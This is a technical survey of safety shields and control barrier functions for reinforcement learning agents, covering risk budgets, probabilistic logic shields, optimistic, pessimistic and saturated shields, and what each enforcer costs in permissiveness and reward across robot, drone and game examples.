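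In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues avoid the long preparation by computing the shield while the agent runs. They used a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors to eat apples of its own colour. A snake can change direction only at crossings. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the program calculates the risk of each exit from the next crossing, for all the positions the opponent may have reached by then. If the opponent makes a decision in the meantime, the program can update the result.

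Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, while 20 steps took about three seconds in the worst case. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Könighofer and colleagues can't guarantee that the computation will finish before the agent needs the result. They therefore recommend the method only for agents that can safely wait, so it would suit a warehouse robot better than an aircraft.

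With a 15-step lookahead and only the safest exits permitted, a simple learning agent lost no games through collisions. It won 96 of 100 test games, compared with 54 for an agent that learned without a shield.

A second set of experiments used a more capable learner and compared shields of different strictness. One shield blocked any action with a collision risk above 1%, and another blocked only those above 50%. If no action met the limit, the shield permitted the safest one. The agent with the 1% limit earned slightly less reward during training than the agent with the 50% limit, because it passed up apples whenever there was a small risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

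The agents that trained with a shield also came to depend on it. When Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield in one version of the game, these agents won between 698 and 776 of 1,000 games, while an agent trained without a shield won 870. With the shield in place, every agent won between 906 and 925, including the one trained without it. But in the car-following task that Brorholt and colleagues studied, adding the shield only after training made the result much worse. Whether an agent needs to train with its shield seems to depend on how often the shield will interrupt its learned behavior.

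### Adding a risk budget to the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the risk of the whole episode by making the remaining risk part of the state. The agent starts with a budget equal to the risk limit *p*. Each time it acts, it also assigns a budget to every state that might come next, under two conditions:

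- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may get a budget below the lowest risk achievable from it. A bad state therefore needs a budget of 1.

These conditions guarantee that the probability of reaching a bad state can't exceed *p*. The average budget starts at *p* and can never rise, every episode that has reached a bad state has a budget of 1, and no episode has a budget below 0. The guarantee holds throughout training, even before the agent has learned anything useful.

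On the route with 100 junctions and a risk limit of 0.5%, a robot that waits and crosses at the first junction has about 0.4% of allowed risk left if it gets across. After five such crossings almost none remains, and the robot has to take nearly every detour from then on. It can choose the five junctions as it goes, and it can learn to save its crossings for the junctions with the longest detours.

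The agent may also choose at random between actions, provided that the average risk stays within the limit. At a single junction with a 0.5% limit, it could cross at once 44% of the time and otherwise wait, for an average reward of 9.44. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so it allows individual crossings with a 1% risk, which might surprise a designer who thinks of 0.5% as the maximum for any one crossing.

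Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if this shield uses the exact lowest risk for each state, the best policy it allows earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the risk limit. When *p* is zero, their shield is almost the same as the worst-case shield.

In exchange, the designer must know the probabilities that matter for safety, or at least have an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk in each state. The standard method for computing that risk approaches the true value from below and can underestimate it if stopped early, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a slower method that gives an upper bound. The agent also has more to learn because it must choose budgets as well as actions. Heck and colleagues' optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields track risk without requiring the agent to choose budgets.

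In tests on small grid worlds, a media-streaming task and Pac-Man, the shielded agent stayed within its risk limit throughout training. The Pac-Man test had one ghost and a 1% risk limit over up to 1,000 steps, and its safety model had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one. It learned much more slowly in a grid world where the direct route was too dangerous and it had to find a longer one. But it earned more reward overall than two standard methods that learn to respect a safety limit without a shield.

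The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the known model with an estimate learned during training, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

### When the sensors are uncertain

All of these shields rely on the agent knowing what state it is in. But a car's camera might report only an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead. A shield that needs a definite answer has to round this up to "obstacle" and would round 40% down to "clear".

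Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the sensor's probabilities directly. The designer writes safety rules, for example that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. From the rules and the sensor readings, a program calculates the probability that each action is safe. The shield then changes the agent's policy π to:

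- π⁺(*a*) = π(*a*) × P(safe | *a*) / P(safe)

Here P(safe) is the average probability of safety under the original policy. Actions safer than that average become more likely and the others less likely. Masking is the special case in which every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe.

With an 80% chance of an obstacle, accelerating has a 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% chance of being safe. Suppose the only alternative is braking, which is always safe, and the agent gives each action a probability of 50%. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 22%, which raises the overall probability of safety from 64% to 84%.

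Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the original, according to the safety model. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on risk. In the example, a 16% chance of a crash remains, although braking would have eliminated it. To reduce such risks further, they also penalise the agent for unsafe policies during training.

In three simulated tasks with noisy sensors, Yang and colleagues' agents committed 24.5% fewer violations than agents with a shield that rejects actions outright, and 51.3% fewer than agents with no shield. They also earned slightly more reward. With perfect sensors, the advantage over the rejecting shield was about the same, at 25.7%, so better handling of noise probably explains little of it. A more likely reason is that their agents take the shield into account when they update their policies, while agents behind a rejecting shield learn as if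 it weren't there.

The shield also looked only one step ahead in the main experiments. In a Pac-Man-like game, looking two and three steps ahead reduced violations and increased reward, but the time per evaluation rose from 0.01 seconds with one step to 0.66 seconds with three and 27 seconds with four.

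## Can a shield keep to a risk limit without blocking safe behaviour?

An ideal shield would keep every agent within the risk limit and never interfere with an agent that already stays within it. When the limit is zero, the worst-case shield does both. But Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield can do both.

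### Why no shield can do both

Suppose the delivery robot leaves its depot through a gate that sends it to a north or a south junction with equal probability. At either junction it can cross at once, with a 1% risk of collision, or take a detour with no risk. The five states are the depot, the two junctions, the far side and the collision. The risk limit is 0.5%.

| At the north junction | At the south junction | Risk of collision | Within the limit? |
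|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Detour | 0% | Yes |
| Cross | Detour | 0.5% | Yes |
| Detour | Cross | 0.5% | Yes |
| Cross | Cross | 1% | No |

Now consider how a shield could deal with a robot that would cross at both junctions. There are two cases:

- **The shield stops the robot from crossing at the north junction.** It then also stops a robot that would cross only at the north junction, which is within the limit. The two robots have behaved identically so far, so the shield can't tell them apart.
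- **The shield lets the robot cross at the north junction.** It then has to stop the robot at the south junction, or the total risk would be 1%. But this also stops a robot that would cross only at the south junction, which is within the limit too.

Letting the robot cross some of the time at each junction doesn't help, because that also changes the policies that cross at only one junction. Heck and colleagues' own example has the same structure: risky choices always fail, and the limit is 50%. They adjust the probabilities to cover other limits.

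The risk depends on what the robot would do at both junctions, but the shield only ever observes it at one. The missing information is about the robot, so a better model of the forklifts wouldn't help.

An agent can supply the missing information itself. Under the risk-budget shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proposed in 2025, the robot would have to assign each junction a risk budget before leaving the depot, and the budgets could average at most 0.5%. It could assign 1% to the north junction and 0% to the south, or the reverse, or it could assign 0.5% to each, which would let it cross half the time at both. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove under mild assumptions that a shield of this kind admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. The impossibility result still holds, because it concerns shields that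 observe only what the agent does. But a risk-budget shield requires an agent that can plan a budget, and many agents, including human pilots, only submit actions.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Without a budget from the agent, a shield has to assume how the agent would have acted on the paths it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices there, which they compare to treating it as innocent until proven guilty. Their pessimistic shield assumes that it would have made the riskiest ones.

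Each shield keeps a running tally. At every step, the optimistic shield adds the risk that the agent has just taken on:

- probability of getting this far × (lowest achievable risk after the choice − lowest achievable risk before it)

It permits the choice if the tally is no higher than the risk limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. The pessimistic shield instead adds up the risk that the agent has ruled out:

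- probability of getting this far × (highest possible risk before the choice − highest possible risk after it)

It permits the choice if the tally is at least the highest possible risk at the start minus the limit. If either shield blocks a choice, it allows the agent only its safest actions.

Heck and colleagues illustrate this with the route from the previous section, where the total risk is 10% if the agent skips both optional risks and 27.1% if it takes both. The limit is now 20%, and the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first optional risk.

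| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At most 20 − 10 = 10 points of added risk | At least 27.1 − 20 = 7.1 points of risk ruled out |
| Tally after the coin toss | 4.5 points | 4.05 points |
| Decision | Permit | Refuse |

If the agent also planned to take the second optional risk every time, its total risk would be 23.05%, which is over the limit, but the optimistic shield would never intervene. The tally would end at 8.55 points if the coin led the agent to take the first risk, and at 9 points if it did not. Each tally leaves out the second risk on the other path, and counting the second risk on both paths would give 13.05 points.

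The pessimistic shield makes the agent skip the first risk. This brings the tally to 8.1 points, so the agent may take the second risk, for a total of 19%. But the same shield would stop an agent from taking the first risk even if it would then skip the second, although its total would also be 19%.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit. It steps in once no such policy could have produced the behaviour it has observed, but this can be far too late. For example, suppose there are 100 equally likely paths, each with one choice that is certain to fail, and the limit is 1%. The optimistic shield would permit the fatal choice on every path, because it counts each path's risk separately and each choice adds only 1 percentage point. An agent could therefore fail every time. The pessimistic shield always keeps the agent within the limit, and it intervenes only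 if some policy over the limit is consistent with what it has observed. Early in an episode, such a policy nearly always exists.

Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic shield did well in Heck and colleagues' experiments. In a drone delivery task with a 1% risk limit, an agent using the optimistic shield had about a 16% probability of crashing. The pessimistic shield allowed about as little behaviour as the worst-case shield in every test.

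### Shields that cannot permit anything more

At the two junctions, the pessimistic shield forces the robot to take both detours and leaves the whole 0.5% risk limit unused. A shield could safely permit crossing at the north junction if it never permitted crossing at the south. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning that it could not permit any further policy without exceeding the limit.

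A shield that permits crossing only at the south junction is also saturated, as is one that lets the robot cross up to 30% of the time at the north junction and up to 70% at the south. None of these shields is more permissive than the others, since each permits policies that the others block.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their general proof doesn't provide a way to compute one. They therefore build shields that get closer to saturation step by step:

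1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take one choice from a log of the agent's behaviour, along with the history that led to it.
3. Calculate the highest risk that any agent could reach if the shield permitted this choice after this history, in addition to everything it already permits.
4. Add the permission if that risk is within the limit, and discard it otherwise. Then go on to the next choice.

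The shield is safe at every stage because it never adds a permission that would exceed the limit. However, which permissions it adds depends on the order of the log. If crossing at the north junction comes first, it uses up the whole limit, even if the north detour is short and the south detour is long. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the candidates with another shield first, so that less useful choices don't use up the limit before better ones.

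The designer builds an offline shield from a log collected beforehand. An online shield starts without a log and adds permissions after each episode, based on what the agent proposed. It therefore blocks a risky choice the first time, even if it will permit the same choice from the next episode on.

Updating only between episodes prevents the shield from approving a crossing at each junction separately, because the permissions are already fixed when the robot reaches the gate. Suppose the shield updated immediately instead. When the robot arrived at the north junction and proposed to cross, the shield would calculate a risk of 0.5% and permit it. If the gate had sent the robot south, the shield would have permitted crossing there by the same calculation. The robot's risk on leaving the depot would therefore be 1%.

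Heck and colleagues also build memoryless shields, which base each permission on the current state instead of the full history. The same permission applies every time the agent returns to a state, so the shield needs less data. But it can't permit the second risk on the route only when the agent has skipped the first.

### Earlier work on permissive controllers

Long before researchers applied shields to learning agents, they studied how much freedom a controller can leave. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) compared strategies in games without probabilities by the set of behaviours each strategy allows. They showed that a single most permissive winning strategy exists only in games where winning amounts to avoiding bad states.

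For example, suppose a robot must eventually deliver its parcel but may drive laps of the depot first. A controller that allows five laps satisfies this rule, and one that allows six is more permissive. Any limit on laps can be raised, but with no limit the robot might never deliver the parcel. Bernet and colleagues therefore aim for a strategy that allows every behaviour that any memoryless winning strategy allows, and prove that one always exists.

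Later work scored permissiveness. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) uses the average number or weight of the moves that a strategy blocks. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) applies scores to probabilistic models. The designer sets a penalty for forbidding each action. A solver then looks for the set of permitted actions with the lowest total penalty, subject to the rule holding whichever permitted actions the agent takes.

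The designer can choose between saturated shields by assigning penalties to blocked actions. If blocking the crossing has a penalty of 4 at the north junction and 1 at the south, the solver will permit the crossing at the north. When adding up the penalties, the designer can weight all states equally or by how likely the agent is to reach them.

The drawback is that the problem is NP-hard, as Dräger and colleagues prove, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. But their solver produces increasingly permissive controllers that all satisfy the rule, so the designer can stop it early. Heck and colleagues avoid the search by considering only choices that the agent has proposed, but they cannot guarantee that the permissions are the most valuable ones.

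Dräger and colleagues allow controllers that forbid an action only some of the time. These can score better than any fixed set of permissions, but sometimes there is no best score. Suppose a robot may either wait or go, and must eventually go. Forbidding the wait with any probability above zero ensures that the robot eventually goes. A lower probability always gives a better score, but at zero the robot could wait forever.

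### What the new shields permitted in tests

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on the slippery corridor and the battery-powered device from the previous section, and on two drone delivery tasks, one small and one large. The largest model had about 87,000 states. In each model, they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They tried three risk limits per model and built the offline shields from a million steps of each agent's behaviour.

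These are some of the results for a limit of 20%. The last five columns show the share of the agent's choices that each shield permitted, and an asterisk means the agent exceeded the limit.

| Task and agent | Risk without shield | Worst-case | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 12.5% | 2% | 74% | 94% | 97% | 74% |
| Device, greedy | 47.9% | 77% | 100%* | 87% | 91% | 92% |
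| Small drone, greedy | 24.0% | 21% | 100%* | 54% | 66% | 24% |
| Small drone, timid | 1.4% | 55% | 100% | 81% | 86% | 64% |
| Small drone, random | 96.2% | 72% | 84% | 72% | 72% | 81% |
| Large drone, greedy | 91.2% | 16% | 92% | 73% | 74% | 16% |

For the greedy agent in the small drone task, the offline shield permitted about three times as many choices as the worst-case shield, and the risk was exactly 20%. The additive δ-shield permitted every choice and left the risk at 24%.

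The gain depended heavily on the limit, though. The offline shield allowed 26% of the same agent's choices with a 5% limit and 22% with a 1% limit, the latter barely more than the worst-case shield allowed. Few drone operators would accept a one-in-five chance of a crash, so the results for the lower limits probably matter more in practice.

In some cases the new shields permitted no more than the worst-case shield. In the corridor with a limit of 5%, the online, offline and memoryless shields all permitted 2% of the greedy and timid agents' choices, the same as the worst-case shield. With the random agent in the small drone task, the offline shield matched the worst-case shield at all three limits, though the memoryless shield permitted more at 5% and 20%. A random agent rarely repeats a long history exactly, so permissions tied to histories are probably of little use to it.

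The timid drone agent shows how a shortage of data can make a shield block safe behaviour. The agent's risk without a shield was only 1.4%, so every intervention under a 20% limit was unnecessary. The offline shield still refused about one choice in seven, and it refused just as many under a 5% limit. This suggests that it refused them because the log lacked some of the agent's usual histories, not because the limit was too strict.

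The additive δ-shield sometimes permitted more than any of the new shields while keeping the risk below 20%. This happened with the timid and random agents in the small drone task and with the greedy agent in the large drone task. But the same kind of shield let the greedy agent exceed the limit in the small drone task, so the designer would have had to check each agent, whereas the new shields guarantee the limit for any agent.

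The shields are also fast enough for many uses. With 50-step episodes, the online shield handled at least 700 checks per second and needed less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. It slows down as episodes get longer. In the small drone task, its speed fell from about 2,200 checks per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. Longer episodes also have many more possible histories, so a robot that works all day would be a much harder case.

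### When the probabilities are only estimates

Heck and colleagues' guarantees require complete knowledge of the MDP, including its probabilities. A designer who estimates those probabilities from data can easily get them wrong. If each crossing has a 1% risk of collision, there is about a 37% chance that 100 practice crossings will include no collisions, and a shield that used the observed collision rate would then treat crossing as harmless.

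Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address this for their risk-budget shield. For each probability, they calculate a range that contains the true value with high confidence, and they build the shield for the worst values in those ranges. After 100 crossings without a collision, a 95% range for the risk would run from 0 to 3.6%. A shield that used the upper end would let the robot cross on only about 14% of its trips from the depot, compared with 50% if it used the true risk of 1%. The range narrows as the designer collects more data, so the shield becomes less conservative.

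The tests used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the agents earned nearly as much reward as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Shields that relied on single estimates often broke the limit with small or moderate numbers of samples. Each safety measurement used only 15 test episodes, too few to detect rare failures reliably, so the proof is stronger evidence for the new shields than these tests are.

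The samples have to include dangerous actions as well as safe ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected theirs in a simulator, where collisions do no harm. The guarantee would hold in a real warehouse only if the simulator reproduced the true probabilities of everything that affects safety.

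## How do control barrier functions set their safety margin?

A control barrier function (CBF) limits how fast a system may approach danger, whereas the shields described so far either permit an action or block it. The limit tightens as the danger gets closer. Control engineers use CBFs in safety filters for robots, drones and vehicles, whose positions and speeds vary continuously.

### The barrier condition

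A barrier function *h* assigns each state a number that is positive where the system is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot driving towards a wall, *h* can simply be the remaining distance. The filter then requires:

- rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

The designer chooses the positive constant α. In principle, the filter only needs to stop *h* from falling once it reaches zero, but Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that this rule would let a robot approach the boundary at full speed. Under the condition above, a robot that always drives as fast as the condition allows covers the same fraction of the remaining distance every second, so it never reaches the boundary.

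Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall and can change its speed instantly. The distance falls at the robot's speed, so the filter caps the speed at 2α, which is 1 metre per second if α is 0.5 and 4 metres per second if α is 2. A robot that drives at the cap all the way takes 4.6 seconds to get within 20 centimetres of the wall with the lower α and 1.2 seconds with the higher one.

To correct a command *u* that breaks the condition, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

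- minimise ‖*u* − *u*_proposed‖²
- subject to: rate of change of *h* under *u* ≥ −α × *h*

This is a quadratic programme, which minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints. Computers can solve such problems many times per second. The constraint is linear if the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does for many robots. The filter changes a command only if it violates the condition. If the proposed command is to move at 3 metres per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second alongside it, the filter with α = 0.5 reduces the first speed to 1 metre per second and leaves the second unchanged.

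### Why a higher α is not always better

A higher α lets the robot go faster, but the robot must also be able to brake as quickly as the speed cap falls. From 2 metres away, staying at the cap requires braking at 0.5 metres per second squared if α is 0.5, and at 8 if α is 2. If the robot can brake at only 1, the fastest speed from which it can stop in 2 metres is 2 metres per second. At that distance, an α of 0.5 caps the speed at 1 metre per second, which is stricter than necessary, and an α of 2 caps it at 4, which allows a crash.

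The problem is that distance alone is a poor barrier for a robot with limited brakes. A better one subtracts the braking distance:

- *h* = distance − speed² / (2 × maximum braking)

Derajić shows that this function is zero at the edge of the largest safe set, so it excludes no state from which the robot could stop. The choice of α now affects only how early the filter steps in. At 2 metres from the wall and 1 metre per second, *h* is 1.5. With α = 0.5, the filter makes the robot brake at 0.25 metres per second squared or more, even though it could still stop from twice that speed. With α = 2, the filter lets it keep accelerating.

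A filter can therefore be too strict because its barrier covers only part of the safe set or because α is low. Raising α fixes only the second problem. If the designer assumed only half the real braking power, as in the earlier car example, no choice of α would admit the safe speeds that the barrier excludes, so the designer would have to change the barrier.

The time between checks also limits α. If the filter checks only once a second and α is 2, a robot 2 metres from the wall is allowed to drive at 4 metres per second and can hit the wall before the next check. In the wall example, α can be at most 1 divided by the time between checks.

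### Allowing for disturbances

A robust CBF requires the same condition to hold under the worst disturbance within a bound. Suppose the floor can carry the robot towards the wall at up to 0.5 metres per second. The robot can again change its speed instantly, and *h* is the distance to the wall.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cap at 2 m, no drift | 1 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Speed cap at 2 m, drift of up to 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
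| Distance at which the cap reaches zero | 1 m | 0.25 m |

If the drift never occurs, the robot stops 1 metre or 0.25 metres short of the wall. This gap equals the bound on the drift divided by α, so the same worst-case assumption leaves a larger gap when α is low. If the drift occurs at full strength, the robot can get closer, because the drift carries it forward while the filter makes it drive backwards to slow the approach.

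Such margins can conflict with each other. If the robot is in the middle of a corridor 1.8 metres wide, where the floor may drift either way, a filter with α = 0.5 requires it to move away from both walls at once, so the quadratic programme has no solution. With α = 2, a solution would exist even in a corridor half a metre wide. Engineers often add a slack variable in such cases, which lets the filter break the condition at a penalty. Derajić notes that the safety guarantee applies only while the slack is zero, so the more cautious setting, α = 0.5, loses the guarantee in this corridor.

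Measuring the disturbance allows a smaller margin. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (2020) uses an estimate of the disturbance when one is available and the worst-case bound otherwise. If the robot measured a drift of 0.1 metres per second, its speed cap at 2 metres with α = 0.5 would be 0.9 metres per second instead of 0.5. Any measurement error would then need its own margin.

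The worst disturbance is easy to find here because it always pushes straight toward the wall. For a barrier that depends on the system's whole future path, finding the worst sequence of disturbances is generally intractable, according to *Safety on the Fly* (2024). The paper's filter simulates a sample of sequences and uses the worst one. The sample may miss a worse sequence, a limitation it shares with the sampled grid shields of Brorholt and colleagues.

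### Computing the largest safe set

The braking-distance barrier is simple enough to derive by hand. For more complicated systems, engineers can use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the continuous counterpart of the game behind a worst-case shield. The opponent picks disturbances to bring the system as close to danger as possible, while the controller tries to keep it as far away as possible. The method computes a value *V* for each state, which *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes as the worst-case margin of safety when both sides play optimally. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial on the method, traces it to the theory of differential games, in which the players act continuously.

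Derajić describes the standard algorithm:

1. Lay a grid over the possible states and set *V* at each grid point to the current distance from danger.
2. Step back a short time. At each point, find the command that does most to raise *V* against the disturbance that does most to lower it, and update *V* accordingly.
3. Wherever the new value exceeds the current distance from danger, replace it with that distance. The smallest margin over a whole journey can't be larger than the margin at its start.
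4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

The safe set consists of the states where *V* is zero or more.

The result is also close to an ideal barrier. Wherever *V* is smooth, some command can prevent it from falling, so the barrier condition can be met for every positive α. But *V* often has kinks, where its rate of change is undefined and the standard proof doesn't apply.

The size of the grid limits this method to about six variables. With 100 points per variable, six variables require a trillion grid points, and a full model of a drone, including its orientation and rotation rates, has about a dozen. Each solution also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that discovers a new obstacle would need to compute a new one.

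Neural networks can approximate *V* without a grid, as *DeepReach* (2020) proposed. Derajić's methods train networks in advance and run them on the robot, and one method handles systems with up to 13 variables. These networks predict only how much to subtract from the measured distance to an obstacle. The amount can't be negative, so a prediction error can't make the filter treat a position inside a detected obstacle as safe. But a network can underestimate the braking distance, so this design provides only part of a safety guarantee.

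### Testing a fallback by simulation

Predictive safety filters check whether the robot, starting from its current state, could still reach safety after the proposed command, so they don't have to compute the whole safe set. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that computes a new backup plan at each step. If the model is exact, the rest of the previous plan still works, so the robot always has a safe plan to follow.

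The margin here depends on where the plan must end and how far ahead it extends. The simplest safe ending is a standstill, clear of any obstacle. If the plan must end this way, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared and plans 1.5 seconds ahead could never exceed 1.5 metres per second, even in an empty hall. A longer plan or a larger set of safe endings would allow higher speeds, but both require more computation.

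Many filters test a fixed fallback instead of searching for a plan. Kim and colleagues compared three such filters in a highway simulation, where a car drove in a clear lane and its fallback was to move to another lane. The main controller kept control on 60.8% of steps under Backup CBF, 67.5% under model predictive shielding and 100% under gatekeeper. Gatekeeper intervened least, as in their corridor simulation described earlier, because it also tests retreats that start later. In the corridor test, running the candidate retreats in parallel simulations cut gatekeeper's computing time from about 11 milliseconds per step to 1.3.

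The filter's performance is still limited by the quality of its fallback. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallbacks at once, chooses one that leaves the agent a wide range of commands, and makes a single correction with a quadratic programme. In its simulations, which included changes in road friction, it failed less often than filters with a single fallback.

### Learning a barrier from data

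Designers can also train a barrier on examples of safe behaviour. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which the result is provably safe. The designer must know the equations of motion, have densely spaced examples and bound how quickly *h* changes between them. For instance, if *h* changes by at most 2 per metre and is −0.2 or lower at every sampled unsafe point, then *h* is negative throughout the unsafe region as long as every point in it is less than 10 centimetres from a sampled one.

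The proof adds conservatism because the barrier can certify only the region around the demonstrations, so it excludes safe places that no expert visited. The certified region may shrink further if the designer also requires large margins at the sampled points.

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, give up the proof of safety so that they can work with unknown equations of motion and camera images. They train on a fixed log of safe and unsafe behaviour. A barrier trained this way may be wrong about unfamiliar states, and the filter itself can steer the robot into them. They therefore penalise the barrier for giving high safety scores to states that random actions would lead to, which lowers the scores of states outside the log.

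In one test, a robot had to navigate around an obstacle using images from above. These are the results for a policy trained to imitate the log:

| Filter | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 98% |
| Learned barrier without the penalty | 6% | 68% |
| Learned barrier with the penalty | 0% | 86% |

The barrier with the penalty was both safer and less obstructive than the one without it. This is probably because the ordinary barrier missed more dangers and also intervened needlessly more often, so being cautious about unfamiliar states prevented some of both mistakes. But there were only 50 runs, and even a true collision rate of nearly 6% would produce no collisions in that many runs about one time in 20.

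The difference was larger in a simulated swimming task with a speed limit. Averaged over five policies, the barrier with the penalty reduced speeding by about 60% and the reward by about 6%, while the ordinary barrier increased speeding by more than half. One of the five policies still exceeded the acceptable level of speeding even with the penalty, so these filters reduce violations but do not rule them out. A margin calibrated on one policy's behaviour can also become invalid when that policy changes.

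### Training an agent behind a barrier

Agents can come to depend on a filter, as they did on the shields in the Snake experiments. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured this in a simulated task where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Some agents trained with a filter, some with a reward penalty for unsafe proposals and for large corrections, and some with both. The figures are success rates in 1,000 random test environments:

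| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

After the filter was removed, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than the agent that had never had one. It had never experienced the consequences of its own unsafe proposals, and nothing in its reward discouraged them. The agent trained with both the filter and the penalty kept most of its safe behaviour.

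Yang and colleagues used the combined method to train a humanoid robot, which then walked around obstacles and climbed stairs up to 30 centimetres high without a filter. Running without a filter avoids interventions based on noisy sensor readings but gives up the runtime guarantee. In the simulated task, the agent trained with the combined method failed in 7.3% of environments without the filter and in 1% with it. I would use this kind of training to reduce interventions, not to replace the enforcer.

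### Correcting earlier to correct less

A CBF filter makes the smallest correction it can at each moment, but this may lead to larger corrections later. A drone heading for an obstacle can fly straight until the barrier condition forces a sharp turn, when a slight turn earlier would have been enough.

In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict the total cost of future corrections. Their filter may change a command that already meets the barrier condition if the network predicts that the change will reduce this total. Every command must still meet the barrier condition, so errors in the network can make the filter inefficient but not unsafe, provided that the barrier and the model of the system are valid.

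They tested it on a simulated drone flying around two spherical obstacles. The cost of each correction is the square of its size, and these are averages over 100 starting states:

| Filter | Total correction cost | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Filter with learned future costs | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Filter that plans 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

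All of these filters kept the drone safe and got it to its goal every time. The learned filter halved the cost of the corrections and used about an eighth of the planning filter's computing time. In one example, it altered an acceptable command at the first step, and the total cost over the flight fell from 218.0 to 93.6. The drone's smallest clearance also grew from about 6 centimetres to 22.

That first correction was a false intervention by the definition used for shields, because the command satisfied the safety rule. Yet it made the flight smoother and kept the drone closer to its controller's commands overall. The squared cost favours many small corrections over one large one, since ten corrections of size 1 total 10 and one of size 10 totals 100. A designer who counted interventions instead could prefer the ordinary filter.

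The experiment used one arrangement of obstacles and a fixed controller. If the controller were still learning, the predicted costs would become outdated and the filter might lose its efficiency, but it would still enforce the barrier.

### How barriers compare with shields

A shield needs a finite list of states and possible transitions, while a CBF needs equations of motion and a suitable function *h*. This makes a CBF practical for many systems with too many states to list. It is much harder to apply to an agent that sends emails, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an email is to a violation or how fast the agent is approaching one.

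Both a worst-case shield and a robust CBF can guarantee safety for every disturbance the model allows. The shield's algorithm ensures that each state in its safe set has at least one permitted action. For a CBF, the designer has to prove separately that such an action exists within the limits of the brakes and motors. Derajić warns that hand-designed barriers often lack this guarantee or cover only part of the safe set.

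A worst-case shield has no equivalent of α. Suppose the wall robot can change its speed instantly, there is no drift, and the filter checks it ten times a second. At a distance of 2 metres, a worst-case shield permits any speed up to 20 metres per second, because the robot could still stop at the next check. A CBF permits the same speeds if α is 10. Any lower α blocks some actions that are safe according to the model, but gives the robot some protection against slow brakes, late sensor readings and other things the model leaves out.

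A designer who would accept a 1% chance of touching the wall can't calculate α from that figure alone. The designer could instead choose a bound that the drift stays within on 99% of runs, and build a robust CBF for that bound. If the rest of the model is accurate, the robot will then touch the wall on at most 1% of runs, and probably fewer, because a drift that briefly exceeds the bound won't always push the robot into the wall.

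## How much task performance does each kind of enforcer cost?

An enforcer can lower an agent's reward in three ways. The safety rule may exclude the most rewarding policy, and even a perfect enforcer can't avoid that loss. The enforcer may also block more than the rule requires. Finally, its corrections may interfere with learning, so that the agent never finds the best policy the enforcer allows.

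At the delivery robot's junction, a rule against any risk of collision cuts the best reward from 10 to 6, however good the enforcer is. With a risk limit of 0.5%, the best acceptable policy averages 9.44, so the rule costs only 0.56. Any further loss depends on the enforcer:

| Safety rule | Enforcer | Best reward it allows | Cost of the rule | Cost of over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | Worst-case shield | 6 | 4 | 0 |
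| At most 0.5% risk | Worst-case shield | 6 | 0.56 | 3.44 |
| At most 0.5% risk | Additive shield, threshold 0.5% | 9 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
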